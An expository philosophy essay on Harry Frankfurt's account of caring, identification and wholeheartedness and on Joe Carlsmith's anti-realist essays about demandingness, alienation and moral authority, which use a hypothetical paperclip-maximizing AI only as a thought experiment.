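# Harry Frankfurt on caring and wholeheartedness, and Joe Carlsmith's anti-realist ethics

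## What did Frankfurt mean by caring and wholeheartedness?

Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023) was an American philosopher who taught at Rockefeller University, Yale and Princeton and wrote chiefly about free will, love and what makes things matter to people. Joe Carlsmith is a younger philosopher whose essays ask how someone who doubts that there are objective values can still act ethically from the heart. Anti-realism here means the view that no values hold independently of what anyone cares about. A realist thinks that people have reasons to do certain things whether or not they know or care about those reasons. For a realist, caring can be a response to value, and that response can be right or wrong. An anti-realist has to explain in terms of caring why anything matters at all, and why love for a daughter should influence how someone lives when a flash of spite should not. Frankfurt worked on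 that explanation for more than thirty years, starting from desire.

### Desires about desires

People have desires, and they also have desires about those desires. Frankfurt (1971) built a theory of persons on this fact in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or get on with some work. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt used "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves someone all the way to action, which can differ from what they intend to do.

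A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug, so as to understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire, but he doesn't want to take the drug and may even arrange things so that he can't. Someone who wants to be moved to act by his desire to concentrate on his work has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. A creature without any second-order volitions is a "wanton". It acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton may deliberate at length about how to get what it wants, but it never considers whether to want it.

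Frankfurt's best-known illustration is a set of drug addicts who all have the same irresistible physical craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him do it, even though the craving is in a plain sense his. He has identified with the desire to refrain. To identify with a desire is to take it as your own, so that acting on it is acting as yourself. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he has no stake in which one moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whichever desire he wanted to act on. Frankfurt nonetheless holds that he takes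 the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, since he has made the desire his own.

### Watson's objection

A second-order volition is still a desire, and Frankfurt granted in a footnote that a person may form one capriciously, without serious thought. Why, then, should the higher desire represent the person when the lower one doesn't?

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) raised the difficulty by asking whether someone could be a wanton about second-order desires. A person might have two conflicting second-order desires and not care which prevails. Watson wrote that to add second-order desires to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". If a third-order desire is needed to settle the conflict, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

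Watson's own remedy was to separate valuing from desiring. In his example, a squash player on the way to a humiliating defeat wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees no good in doing so, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. The urge is not his own, in the sense that matters, because it does not come from what he judges worth doing. A person's judgments of worth together make up a standpoint, and nobody can step back from all of them and still have one. Watson also thought that Frankfurt had the order of deliberation wrong. People mostly ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only rarely which of their desires they should act on. Their second-order volitions follow from the answer.

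Frankfurt anticipated the regress of higher-order desires. In 1971 he wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson called this arbitrary, because refusing to move to a higher order does not explain why the order where one stopped has any authority.

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt tried to remove the arbitrariness with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the sum, then check the check, and never finish. But he has a good reason to stop if he is confident that the answer is right and that more checking would only produce it again. Similarly, a person makes a decisive commitment believing that no further inquiry would change his mind. This is a fair reply to the charge that any stopping point is as good as any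 other. The comparison is shaky in one respect, because a sum has a correct answer regardless of anyone's confidence in it. If nothing outside the person settles which desires to stand behind, it is hard to see what he would check his commitment against, and his confidence starts to look like a prediction that he won't change his mind.

Frankfurt's next answer, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), needs no further act of commitment. He says a person identifies with a desire when he wants it to move him and is satisfied with that, meaning he has no wish to change it. Because satisfaction is the absence of a wish, not a further attitude, it doesn't need a higher attitude to endorse it, so no regress begins.

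That stops the regress, but it does much less to answer Watson's other question, which is why this desire in particular should count as the person's own. People stop resisting their desires for many reasons, including exhaustion. Frankfurt required that the lack of resistance come from the person's understanding of his own condition, which excludes people who are merely thoughtless but not those who are worn out. In his later Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2004) said that people can consent to their desires "in weary resignation" as well as with approval, and that identification is for the most part simply "the default condition". This describes ordinary life better than a hierarchy of volitions does. But an unwilling addict who gives up the struggle because he is tired is now close to a willing one, and it seems odd that fatigue could make the craving his own.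 Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, also questions how far the later additions to the theory succeed.

### Caring and importance

Satisfaction with a desire also falls short of caring about its object, as Frankfurt himself pointed out. A person may have an idle urge to flick away a crumb and be quite willing to act on it. He has no inner conflict, and his will is as free as it could be, but the crumb is unimportant to him and he would not mind if the urge vanished. To care about something, on Frankfurt's account, is to want it and also to want to go on wanting it. A person who cares feels it as a lapse if he neglects the desire, and he is disposed to refresh it when it fades. Caring is thus a lasting commitment that guides conduct and gives a person unity over time, not just the unity at a given moment that a free will provides.

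Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from wanting it strongly and from wanting it for its own sake. In a review of Frankfurt's 2004 book *The Reasons of Love*, Philip Quinn recounts his example of an ice cream cone, which Frankfurt wants simply for the pleasure of eating it but doesn't care about. Frankfurt also separates caring from judging something valuable. Most people can name pursuits they think worthwhile but take no interest in, because the pursuits have no place in their lives. Here he disagrees with Watson, who holds that to think a thing good is already to desire it to some degree. Frankfurt thinks someone can finish judging what is valuable and still not know what to do with his life.

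Frankfurt says that people who care maintain "thematic continuities" in what they want. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, wonders why people should want more coherence than they need to keep their aims from undermining each other. A person may enjoy both Schubert and John Lee Hooker, or take pride in his job and dream of a different life. He attends to the things he cares about and may not be interested in whether they share a theme. This seems right, but Frankfurt can accept most of it. His basic claim is that each care lasts because the person helps it to last, which can be true even if the cares have little to do with each other.

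The title essay of Frankfurt's first collection, *The Importance of What We Care About*, introduced the thesis that caring about things is what makes them important to us, which is the part of his view that matters most to an anti-realist. Vitamins seem to be a counterexample, since they were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them. Frankfurt answers that vitamins were important to the Greeks because they cared about their health, which depends on vitamins. Everything that matters to a person matters either because he cares about it or because it affects something he cares about, so nothing would be important to someone who cared about nothing.

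Frankfurt supports the thesis with an argument. A thing is not important if everything would be just the same without it, so important things must make a difference. Many differences are trivial, however. The thing must therefore make an important difference, and we now need to know which differences are important. He believes that the only way out is to arrive at a difference that somebody actually cares about. It follows that "what should I care about?" cannot be the first question to ask about how to live. A person has to begin with the factual question of what he cares about already. (Frankfurt traces the authority of morality to the same source.)

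The argument is weaker than it looks, because it gives a realist little reason to change their view. It shows that nobody can explain importance by pointing to important differences for ever. A realist can agree and say that some differences, such as whether a child is in agony, are important in themselves. Frankfurt ends the regress at caring and the realist ends it at the agony, and the regress by itself favours neither. An anti-realist who already doubts that agony could matter apart from anyone's concern will find Frankfurt's picture natural. Moran has a related complaint about the order of questions. An inquiry into how to live has to start from some cares, just as an inquiry into the facts has to start from some beliefs, but either inquiry may revise its starting points.

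### Love and volitional necessity

Frankfurt regards love as one way of caring, and his favourite example is parental love because romantic love involves so much else. According to Quinn, he regards four features as necessary to love. A father who gets up in the night when his small daughter is ill can illustrate them. He acts for her sake, not for what he will get out of it. He would not accept another child in her place, however similar. He takes her interests as his own, so he does badly when she does. And he could not stop loving her by deciding to. These features concern what the father is disposed to do and to count as a reason. Warm feelings usually accompany love, but Frankfurt thinks it can exist without them.

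Frankfurt thinks the daughter is valuable to her father because he loves her, whereas a realist would probably say that he loves her because he sees how valuable she is. Frankfurt's evidence is that parents have genuinely loved children in whom they could see no particular merit. On his view, the father needs no reason to love his daughter, but loving her gives him many reasons to act. When he sees that she needs water, for example, he doesn't have to ask whether he has a reason to fetch it.

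In the same case, Frankfurt imagines that out of nowhere he feels a desire to kill his beloved son. He thinks he has no reason at all to do it, because a desire alone doesn't give anyone a reason. He finds it preposterous to say that he has a weak reason, which much stronger reasons outweigh. Instead, he has to decide whether to identify with the desire and let it count for something in his deliberation, however little, or to reject it and shut it out completely.

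Love also limits what a person can do. In "On the Necessity of Ideals" Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. She decides to do it, but when the moment comes she can't bring herself to, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the arguments and nobody is holding her back. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity, a limit on what a person can bring themselves to will that comes from what they care about. The example is awkward because, if adoption really would be better for the child, the mother's concern for the child's good is a reason to go through with it, while her inability to part with the child stops her. Love as Frankfurt defines it includes both, and they can conflict.

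Frankfurt distinguishes the mother from an addict, who also can't help himself. Compulsion works on the addict from outside his will, and he submits to it unwillingly. The mother endorses the force that stops her. She cannot bring herself to give up the child, and she has no wish to become someone who could. J. David Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, reconstructs the idea in three steps. First, the person is unable to choose something. Second, she endorses the motive that produces this inability, since otherwise it would be merely a phobia. Third, she cannot help endorsing it, since otherwise she could withdraw the endorsement and the limit would not belong to her nature. Velleman remarks that the earlier regress may return here, because the person presumably has to endorse the higher inability as well. Satisfaction would have to end this regress too.

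Frankfurt concluded that such necessities define who a particular person is. Agamemnon loved both his daughter and his army, and had to sacrifice one of them. Frankfurt wrote that Agamemnon betrayed himself in betraying one of these loves, and that there is a sense in which the man he had been no longer existed. Velleman replies that the legend would lose much of its power if the man who sacrificed his daughter did not survive to be murdered by his wife. Velleman is surely right about literal survival. But Frankfurt's theory depends less on that question than his phrasing suggests, because a love can have authority over a man's choices even if he would still exist after betraying it.

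Frankfurt says that parents generally care about small children purely for the children's sake. Quinn suspects that this holds only where people can expect to manage without their children's support in old age. He may well be right about parents, but Frankfurt's definition of love can still stand, since a parent may want a child to flourish for the child's own sake and also hope for help later.

### The undivided will

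Wholeheartedness, in Frankfurt's sense, is a state of the will in which a person stands behind a desire or love without reservation. He thought it was a kind of health, but not that it made anyone good, and he allowed that a wholehearted person might love terrible things. He thought it was worth wanting because an undivided will is free of internal obstruction, and because a divided will defeats itself, much as a contradictory belief does, by pushing a person in opposite directions at once.

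The comparison with belief is the weaker of the two. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, but, as Moran points out, two conflicting desires may both be for something worth having. Someone who discovers that he can't satisfy both doesn't yet have a reason to drop either. If he puts up with the conflict for a while, he may find a way to pursue both, perhaps by compromising on something else. Moran also thinks the ideal can tempt people to care about less, since that is the quickest way to become wholehearted.

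Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, similarly argue that wholeheartedness is not an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. Christian Golden, in *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, objects to wholeheartedness as an account of integrity, because a person who admires unity and consistency above all will see ambivalence as a defect of character. Golden would replace the ideal with humility, which means accepting that a self is multiple and precarious, and valuing the losses and upheavals through which people learn and change.

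Some of this criticism is aimed at a stronger view than Frankfurt held. Golden describes Frankfurt's ideal agent as purging her mind of conflict. But Frankfurt wrote in "The Faintest Passion" that a wholehearted person can still be troubled by inner opposition, as long as he is "resolutely on the side of one of the forces struggling within him". The opposing desire may remain as strong as ever, but the conflict is now between that desire and the person, instead of between two desires. A father can keenly long for the life he would have had without children and still be wholehearted about them, if he has no doubt about which side he is on.

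Velleman objects to this answer. His example is Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who desperately loved his father and also hated him. The man told Freud that his hostile thoughts were entirely foreign to him. He remembered committing a "criminal act" but did not recognise himself as its author. Freud traced the illness to the way the man had cut off his hatred, which kept it from mixing with his love and softening. Velleman thinks the man was suffering from something very like Frankfurt's cure, and should instead have accepted that he was ambivalent and that the hatred was part of him. He suspects that people like the ideal of wholeheartedness because they are afraid of their own emotions.

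One case history, as Freud interpreted it, is thin evidence about mental health in general, although Velleman adds that common sense about being angry with people one loves supports the same conclusion. He also concedes that the Rat Man hid his hatred from himself, while Frankfurt wants people to reject a desire knowingly. The concession may be too generous, because Frankfurt's account in the Stanford lectures is fairly close to what Freud saw in his patient. Frankfurt compares the rejection of unacceptable desires to an immune response, says that it may happen without our being aware of it, and speaks of "barriers of repression and inhibition".

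Frankfurt has a milder option, which Velleman discusses rather briefly. To identify with a desire, a person only has to give it some place in his order of priorities, even a very low one. The Rat Man could have accepted his anger as his own, given it a little weight, and ranked his love for his father far above it. He would then have been resolved without disowning either feeling. Velleman would probably still want more, since he thinks anger and love towards the same person have to change each other, and ranking one below the other leaves both unchanged.

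## Is morality a cost imposed on us, or part of what we care about?

A person may know what he loves and stand behind it without reservation, and still feel that moral demands are imposed on him from outside. Peter Singer gave the best-known example of such a demand. He argues that if you pass a pond where a child is drowning, you are obliged to wade in and rescue the child, even though it would ruin your clothes. He also argues that many people today are in much the same position toward the world's poor, whom they could help by giving money away.

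Carlsmith (2020), in *Wholehearted choices and “morality as taxes”*, doesn't try to refute this, but he worries that it tends to leave people with a reluctant, defensive attitude. They think of themselves as having a domain of their own, where they choose according to what they want and care about, and of morality as a sort of tax on that domain for other purposes. They hope the tax won't be too high, and wonder how little they can pay without breaking the rules. Carlsmith sees the same attitude in the philosophical literature on demandingness, which is largely about which sacrifices people have to make for others and which they may refuse.

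### The walk in the forest

Carlsmith offers a different case, in which he is setting off on a fall afternoon for a forest walk he has looked forward to all week. He notices a commotion far away by the river, but he can't see it clearly and the light is fading, so he carries on. Later he learns that a man in his early forties drowned there, pinned under machinery. The five people with him, including his wife and son, weren't strong enough to lift it, but with one more person they might have been.

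Carlsmith reacts by wishing he had gone to the river. He would gladly give up one beautiful walk so that the man could have decades more of life. He is less concerned with whether he did anything wrong, and feels regret more than guilt. This is partly because the walker didn't know that anyone was in danger. There is little to reproach him for, so he doesn't need to defend himself and can keep his attention on the man who died. It also helps that he would be giving up a walk rather than an expensive suit, which sounds frivolous. Carlsmith values his walks, so he can feel that losing one is a real loss and still find the choice clear.

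The case does make the choice easier than it would be at the time, because the walker has already had his walk when he hears about the death, and he gives up nothing by wishing he hadn't taken it. His ignorance also keeps guilt out of the story, whereas people deciding whether to give to charity know far more than he did, even if they can't be sure exactly what their money will do. Carlsmith conceded this second point in a podcast interview, *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023). The case does support his modest claim that people can care about a stranger in the same way that they care about other things in their lives. He said that he wanted people to notice this, and that he didn't mean to change the debate about Singer in any structural way.

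In the same interview, he distinguished caring from two other ways of thinking about altruism. One stresses obligation, the idea that people will be bad if they don't help, which he finds too coercive. The other stresses opportunity, the idea that the chance to save a life is thrilling, which he finds too cheerful for a subject with so much grief in it. Someone who simply cares wants the man to live, and may be very sad about it.

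### Reasons not to look

Carlsmith also argues that the tax picture rewards people for not knowing who needs help. Suppose you care about your walk, and not about a man who is drowning nearby. If you see him clearly, you have to give up the walk or do wrong. If you don't see him, you may have no obligation to help, because people's obligations depend partly on what they believe and notice. Seeing him would take away something you care about and give you nothing you care about in return, so you will be glad if bad light hid him. Next time, you have an incentive not to look too closely, and perhaps to persuade yourself that the noise you heard was nothing. Morality condemns that self-deception too, but on the tax picture this is just another demand you would rather not hear about.

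Someone who cares about the man, by contrast, loses something he wants by not finding out. A father wants to know whether his daughter is ill, even if the news will keep him awake. People who care look away too. They put off medical tests, and one of Carlsmith's later examples is a driver who won't accept that he took a wrong turn three hours ago because he would have to drive all the way back. Caring doesn't prevent self-deception, but it changes what self-deception can achieve. The reluctant taxpayer who doesn't look keeps his walk and is better off by his own standards, while the driver gets further from where he wants to be.

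Carlsmith doesn't say that it is baseless to think of morality as a constraint on what we care about, or that a wholehearted approach settles every question about how much to give. He also doesn't claim to be original, and mentions Nate Soares, who had written about harmful uses of the word "should", and various effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) who already preferred not to talk about obligation.

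### No guarantee that caring is cheap

Carlsmith (2021), in *Care and demandingness*, gives a reason to doubt that morality becomes less demanding once caring takes the place of duty. A demandingness objection, as he defines it, treats a claim as more likely to be false because it would require great sacrifices. People often object in this way to utilitarianism, which on a simple reading requires people to keep giving until they would lose more than others gain.

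The demands morality would place on us are not evidence against it, just as having to cancel a canoe trip if a storm came would not make the storm less likely. Nor do those demands show that morality isn't worth caring about. If my true love is waiting at the top of a mountain, the exhausting climb doesn't make the love less valuable. If the climb is worth it and I refuse, I give up something I care about more for something I care about less.

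Carlsmith allows that morality's demands might be limited, depending on what morality is. Suppose it is a set of norms by which people govern their life together, and which they enforce with blame. Few people would accept or obey norms that were too demanding, so it makes sense to expect a limit, just as there is a limit to how high a government can set its taxes. The limit can't be a simple one, because common-sense morality is sometimes very demanding. It forbids a dying man to run someone over on his way to the hospital, even if he will die otherwise. People find it much harder to believe that morality could take over a whole life in ordinary circumstances. But the more that helping others is continuous with caring about them, the less reason there is to expect any such limit. If you really understood what was at stake, you might want to give a great deal, just as you might want to pay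 a great deal for a treatment that saved your legs.

The view of morality as a tax therefore has one advantage over Carlsmith's own. It makes people resentful, but it also lets them say they have done all that is required. Someone who helps because he cares has no such requirement to meet, so he can only ask whether the next sacrifice is worth making.

Carlsmith's argument applies where the value of a thing is independent of its cost. A commenter on the essay objected that only a naive moral realist can compare ethics with empirical facts in this way. If values depend on our attitudes, it isn't obvious that they could turn out to be anything at all. The objection has some force, because a person's concern for strangers might fade once he saw what it would require of him. Frankfurt's account of love partly supports Carlsmith's argument. A father can't stop loving his daughter by deciding to,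 so he won't love her any less when he learns what her treatment costs.

However, Frankfurt also thinks that love is risky, and that people naturally hold back from it until they are satisfied that it is worth the risk. Someone might therefore keep away from the river to avoid starting to care about the people there. He wouldn't be betraying anything he already loves. Carlsmith would ask what this man would care about if he understood what was happening, but it is not clear why a concern he has never felt should count against him.

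### Rescues without end

Another reader, commenting on the forest essay, accepted the drowning case but objected to how it is used. For Singer, each time you pull someone out of the river, there is another person to save, until you long for a day when nobody needs you, or put in earplugs and go for your walk. A second reader replied with passages from Soares's blog in which Soares says that if the work will never be finished, rest can't wait until it is, and has to be part of what a person does along the way. The first reader mostly agreed but thought this counted against the example. If the world is really like a man drowning, the right response is heroic and immediate, and nobody can live like that permanently. He thought people who try will end in "crippling scrupulosity or total indifference", so he would drop the comparison altogether.

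A third reader imagined wrecking his own car, at a cost of $5,000, to save a pedestrian from another driver. He would do it once and probably twice, but the third time he would drive on and start looking for a more systematic solution.

Carlsmith doesn't seem to have answered any of these readers at the time. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he agreed that his case doesn't deal with a world where someone is drowning on every walk. He says more in *Care and demandingness*, where he warns against making extreme sacrifices for the first compelling argument that comes along. He argues that people burn out, that they are more useful when they are healthy, and that they should be especially unsure about drastic actions they feel a lot of inner resistance to. He also suggests that people who decide against doing something demanding should see whether they can make that choice wholeheartedly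 too.

This last suggestion seems the most promising. On this view, a person can sometimes take the walk because walks matter to him too, without showing that he has met some quota. It will still pain him if he knows that people are drowning. But the pain comes from the state of the world, and a person who felt none would not care very much about the people in the river.

One comment on *Care and demandingness* raises a different difficulty. People care about many things, including what they care about and what sort of person they are, so an unlimited moral demand might conflict with a person's higher-order values even if he sincerely cares about the people it would help. In Frankfurt's terms, a woman may want her concern for strangers to move her, but only up to a point, because she doesn't want to become someone who treats her friends mainly as a means to staying productive.

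Carlsmith partly anticipates the objection. He says what we care about is complex, and that people should be very cautious about anything that threatens to take over their lives. His main claim also still holds, because the woman's limit comes from her own cares, and nothing guarantees that she will have such a limit or that it will be comfortable. But the objection weakens the comparison with the mountain. The climber has one great love and an obstacle in the way, whereas the woman has to decide how much room a love should have in her life, and better information about the strangers' suffering may not settle that.

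### Morality and the authority of love

Carlsmith and Frankfurt use "wholehearted" somewhat differently. For Frankfurt, it describes a will without reservations. For Carlsmith, to act wholeheartedly is to do what you should because you see and want what is at stake, not because you must. He expects "a kind of clarity and unity of purpose" from someone who holds both sides of a choice accurately in mind. The unity is close to Frankfurt's idea, but Carlsmith adds the accuracy. A man could be wholehearted about his walks, in Frankfurt's sense, without ever wondering what was happening at the river. Carlsmith's two essays don't mention Frankfurt, and neither does *On sincerity*, his longer essay that covers weakness of will and inner harmony, so the likeness is not evidence of influence.

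Carlsmith and Frankfurt also differ about necessity. Carlsmith takes "I have to" as a sign that the speaker feels forced. Frankfurt thinks the necessities of wholehearted love "may be irresistible, but they are not coercive", because the lover's own will imposes them. Frankfurt seems right, since a father who leaves a party early and says he has to get home to his sick daughter isn't complaining that he is being forced to go.

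Frankfurt is in one way more radical than Carlsmith about the authority of morality. He holds that practical reason gets its authority from love, so nobody can establish by reason alone that people must be moral. He points out that we respond differently to sinners and fools. If immorality were a failure of reasoning, a wrongdoer would only have shown that he was bad at following proofs, but we think he has shown something more intimate about himself. Morality is chiefly concerned with how we treat other people, and Frankfurt knows of no convincing argument that this must always matter most. Someone who knew exactly what morality required would still have to decide how much to care about it.

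Frankfurt thinks that moral principles spell out what human beings cannot help caring about, so he doesn't conclude that morality is a matter of taste. He also thinks these principles offer an ideal of life together that people come to love. In his view, blame is anger at someone who has deliberately damaged that ideal, and guilt is the same anger turned on oneself. This complicates Carlsmith's contrast between guilt and regret. If Frankfurt is right, a person can feel guilty because he has damaged something he loves, so his guilt is as much his own as his regret.

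Frankfurt's account has a gap, though, because his examples of things that nobody can help caring about mostly concern one's own life. They are staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with other people, and being free from chronic suffering and boredom. Someone may be unable to help caring about all of these and still not care whether a stranger drowns.

In her reply to Frankfurt, *Morality and the Logic of Caring* (2006), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that caring itself commits us to morality, so we are not free to decide afterwards how much morality matters. Kantian arguments of this kind usually rely on consistency. For example, a father thinks that his love for his daughter gives other people a reason not to harm her. Other parents love their children just as he loves his, so he has to accept that their love gives him a reason not to harm their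 children.

Frankfurt can resist the first step. On his account, the father's love gives him reasons, but he loves this particular girl, not children in general. The father can therefore admit that a stranger loves her son just as much without being committed to doing anything about it. Frankfurt even accepts that some people's loves may require them to destroy what others love, and that neither side need be mistaken. This view is consistent, but it leaves Frankfurt with little to say to a man who fully understands what is happening at the river and walks on.

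Carlsmith's motive for helping strangers lies somewhere between the two. He told Wiblin and colleagues that other people are just as real as he is, although his mind puts much less effort into representing them, and that he wants to live in a way that reflects their being just as real. He doesn't claim that consistency requires this. A man could agree that the stranger was real and still prefer his walk without contradicting himself. Others could be angry with him, with good reason on Frankfurt's view, but they might have no argument that would persuade him.

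## Can an anti-realist be wholehearted about what they should do?

Carlsmith's *Alienation and meta-ethics*, the follow-up to his forest essay, is about people who want to do what they should, but might find that what they should do means nothing to them. They differ from the man who sees a stranger drowning and walks on, who doesn't want to do what morality requires. Carlsmith asks whether you could fully understand the world and the consequences of your actions and still find no appeal at all in what you should do, which he calls alienation. By "should" he means your verdict after taking everything into account, moral or not, so the question covers eating a cupcake or going back to graduate school as well as rescuing someone.

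### Three views

Carlsmith illustrates alienation with a thought experiment. Suppose that the highest good is to make as much helium gas as possible, and that future philosophers prove it. Carlsmith stipulates that they understand everything there is to understand. They can find no flaw in the proof, but they still don't care about making helium. The whole species would then resemble sociopaths, and aliens with a better moral sense would be appalled to see people wasting their time on games and love when they could be making helium. A few dutiful people might start making it anyway, simply because they should, and try to raise their children to like it.

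According to externalist realism, what you should do is a fact independent of your values. You can know this fact completely yet feel no pull towards it, just as you can know a minor-league player's batting average and not care.

Internalist realists also think that what you should do is independent of your values, but they hold that anyone who fully understood it would want to do it. If helium were the highest good, the aliens could eventually get us to see what was good about it. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing kind of realism, but he doubts that anyone can explain how it works, because facts usually move people only if they connect with something those people already want. It would be strange if one class of facts could change people's motives regardless of what they already wanted.

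According to internalist anti-realism, what you should do depends on what you care about. In the versions Carlsmith takes most seriously, it depends on what you would care about if you understood everything fully and vividly. This rules out alienation, because what you should do just is whatever you would want with that understanding.

Carlsmith compares the views by asking what each implies for a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

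| View | Does what you should do depend on your values? | Does full understanding bring the two into harmony? | What should a paperclip maximizer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | No | No | Promote flourishing, or whatever is really good |
| Internalist realism | No | Yes | Promote flourishing, or whatever is really good |
| Internalist anti-realism | Yes | Yes | Make paperclips |

A reader of the essay pointed out that the table leaves out a fourth combination, in which what you should do depends on your values but you may still not be reconciled to it even when you fully understand it. A mathematician chooses which objects to study, but what is true of them doesn't depend on him and may not be what he expected. It seems possible that someone's values could similarly pick out a standard whose requirements turn out to repel him. Carlsmith's anti-realist avoids this only by defining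 what you should do in terms of what you would want in the end, so that a standard that still repelled you would not be yours.

Frankfurt belongs near the bottom row, though he starts from what people actually care about. He says in a footnote that importance might also depend on what they would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, and he thinks his theory could easily accommodate this.

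### The prisoner in Hell

Carlsmith finds that the distinction between externalist realism and the two internalist views, internalist realism and anti-realism, matters more in his own life than the usual one between realism and anti-realism. If either internalist view is true, someone who tries to see the world truly and do what he should is also serving what the wisest version of himself would care about. If externalist realism is true, he might finish all his inquiries and still find the values that ought to govern his life foreign to him. He could obey them, but not wholeheartedly in Carlsmith's sense, because he would never see why it was worth doing.

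Carlsmith illustrates this with an example. After you die, you find yourself in a cage in Hell. Demon guards tell you that you have done great wrongs, and that God wills you to stay there, possibly for ever, without trying to escape. You can't see that this is just. On both internalist views, you would wholeheartedly endorse the right choice if you understood the situation. You might realise that the punishment was right, or that God was your adversary and you ought to resist him and free the other prisoners. Externalist realism allows a worse possibility, that you should stay in the cage but could never understand why, however wise you became.

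On both internalist views, the prisoner can be sure that what he should do matches what his wiser self would accept, but for different reasons. The internalist realist thinks his wiser self would accept the punishment because it had seen that the punishment was just, whereas the anti-realist thinks the punishment is right for him because his wiser self would accept it. For the anti-realist, the match is true by definition, and it would hold equally for a prisoner whose settled wish was to torment the others. So an anti-realist can be wholehearted about what he should do, but only by giving up the idea that his wisest self could be wrong.

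The prisoner also can't work out from the assurance what to do today. Carlsmith admits it might be little comfort as the days went by, but he thinks expecting to endorse being there would make a big difference to him.

### Chappell's reply

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends externalist realism, replied in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021). He denies that externalists must leave open the possibility that the highest good is helium. On his view, the fundamental truths about value could not have been different, and anyone who isn't a sceptic already knows some of them, for instance that pain is bad and that helium isn't the ultimate good. Internalists can rule out helium too, on the ground that the highest good can't be something that would never appeal to us, but Chappell thinks this is the wrong reason. He thinks the trouble with maximizing helium is that people matter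 and helium doesn't. This would be true even if someone wanted nothing but helium after ideal reflection, and a good theory should let us say that this person is mistaken.

Chappell also wants to allow that our idealized selves could make smaller mistakes. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Someone might think, for example, that it has some chance of being true, yet be nearly certain that he would not believe it even on ideal reflection. An internalist has to say that the view is false if this person's idealized self would reject it. Chappell thinks we should be open to its being true anyway.

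Chappell's reply answers the helium example, because a theory about what kind of facts moral facts are doesn't oblige anyone to give up the ones they know. But the reply only protects people whose values are already roughly right, and Chappell accepts that moral reality might baffle others. The prisoner in Hell has just heard from his guards that his values are badly wrong, and he can't refute them by consulting those same values. The surprises that Chappell welcomes are also small cases of alienation, since a person might have to act on a principle whose merits he could never see. Chappell counts this in favour of externalism. The reply reduces Carlsmith's worry to one that most people could live with, but doesn't eliminate it.

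Chappell is a little unfair to internalist realists. Unlike anti-realists, they can say that anyone who still wants only helium hasn't fully understood.

### Cruelty without error

If Clippy, Carlsmith's name for the paperclip maximizer, would still want paperclips however much it learned, an anti-realist seems to have to say that it should make them, even if that means killing someone. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith imagines that you and Clippy both come across an empty planet. You want to build a utopia, Clippy wants to make paperclips, and neither of you will share or compromise. So you fight, and from an impartial standpoint your fight is no different from one between Clippy and a machine that wants staples. You can define "good" so that "joy is good" is true when you say it, and would stay true even if you came to prefer paperclips, but Clippy can do the same with "paperclips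 are good."

Human examples are more disturbing. Philosophers discuss an "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants only to make others suffer as much as possible and would still want this after any amount of reflection. A subjectivist once told Carlsmith that the Nazis acted wrongly because, if they had been better informed, their own values would not have endorsed what they did. She thought they really wanted a kind of security. Even if she was right, people don't seem to need to know this before they condemn the Nazis. Her explanation also doesn't apply to Caligula, who isn't confused about what he wants.

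Carlsmith thinks that something would be missing even if every wrongdoer were confused. He describes a group of bored men who go into an alley and beat a frightened homeless man for fun. If he told them to stop, he feels he would be speaking with an authority beyond his own and the victim's. He would be doing more than telling them what he wants, threatening them, or advising them that they will regret it. Carlsmith draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who uses Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. If a man is standing on your toe, you can counsel him that the world would be better by his own lights if he moved, or you can command him to get off. If Bob refuses cancer treatment, he may be making a terrible mistake, but that doesn't normally entitle you to order him to have it.

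So objective values would not supply this authority by themselves. Suppose it were objectively true that everyone should maximize pleasure. You could correctly tell the men in the alley that they were failing to do so, but this would still be counsel. Carlsmith concludes that subjectivism may be missing something other than objective values, and that a subjectivist might be able to provide it. He is interested in norms that very different agents have strong reason to commit to and enforce, because the norms let them all pursue their own ends without needless conflict. When you tell the men to stop, you treat them as members of a community with such norms, rather than like tigers or avalanches.

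The alley is a hard case for this proposal. Agents have reason to cooperate when they stand to lose from conflict, but the homeless man can't hurt his attackers and has nothing to offer them. Carlsmith suggests that the men might have reason to commit to the norms from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which person in the alley they would be. They would surely forbid beatings then. But in the alley they know who they are, and a subjectivist still has to explain why a choice they would make in ignorance should bind them.

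One reader offered a simpler explanation: "Stop" relies on values the speaker and the men probably share. Some of the men might pause and notice that they agree, while others would laugh and carry on. This explains why saying "Stop" is sensible, but it gives the speaker no authority over the men who laugh.

Carlsmith admits that cooperative norms don't capture his own reaction to the beating, which feels more as if "God roars in anger". He sometimes imagines learning that moral realism is true after all, and wondering whether part of him had known it all along. But he thinks the odds are strongly against the kind of realism he has in mind, and he doesn't want to pretend otherwise.

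### Frankfurt on monstrous preferences

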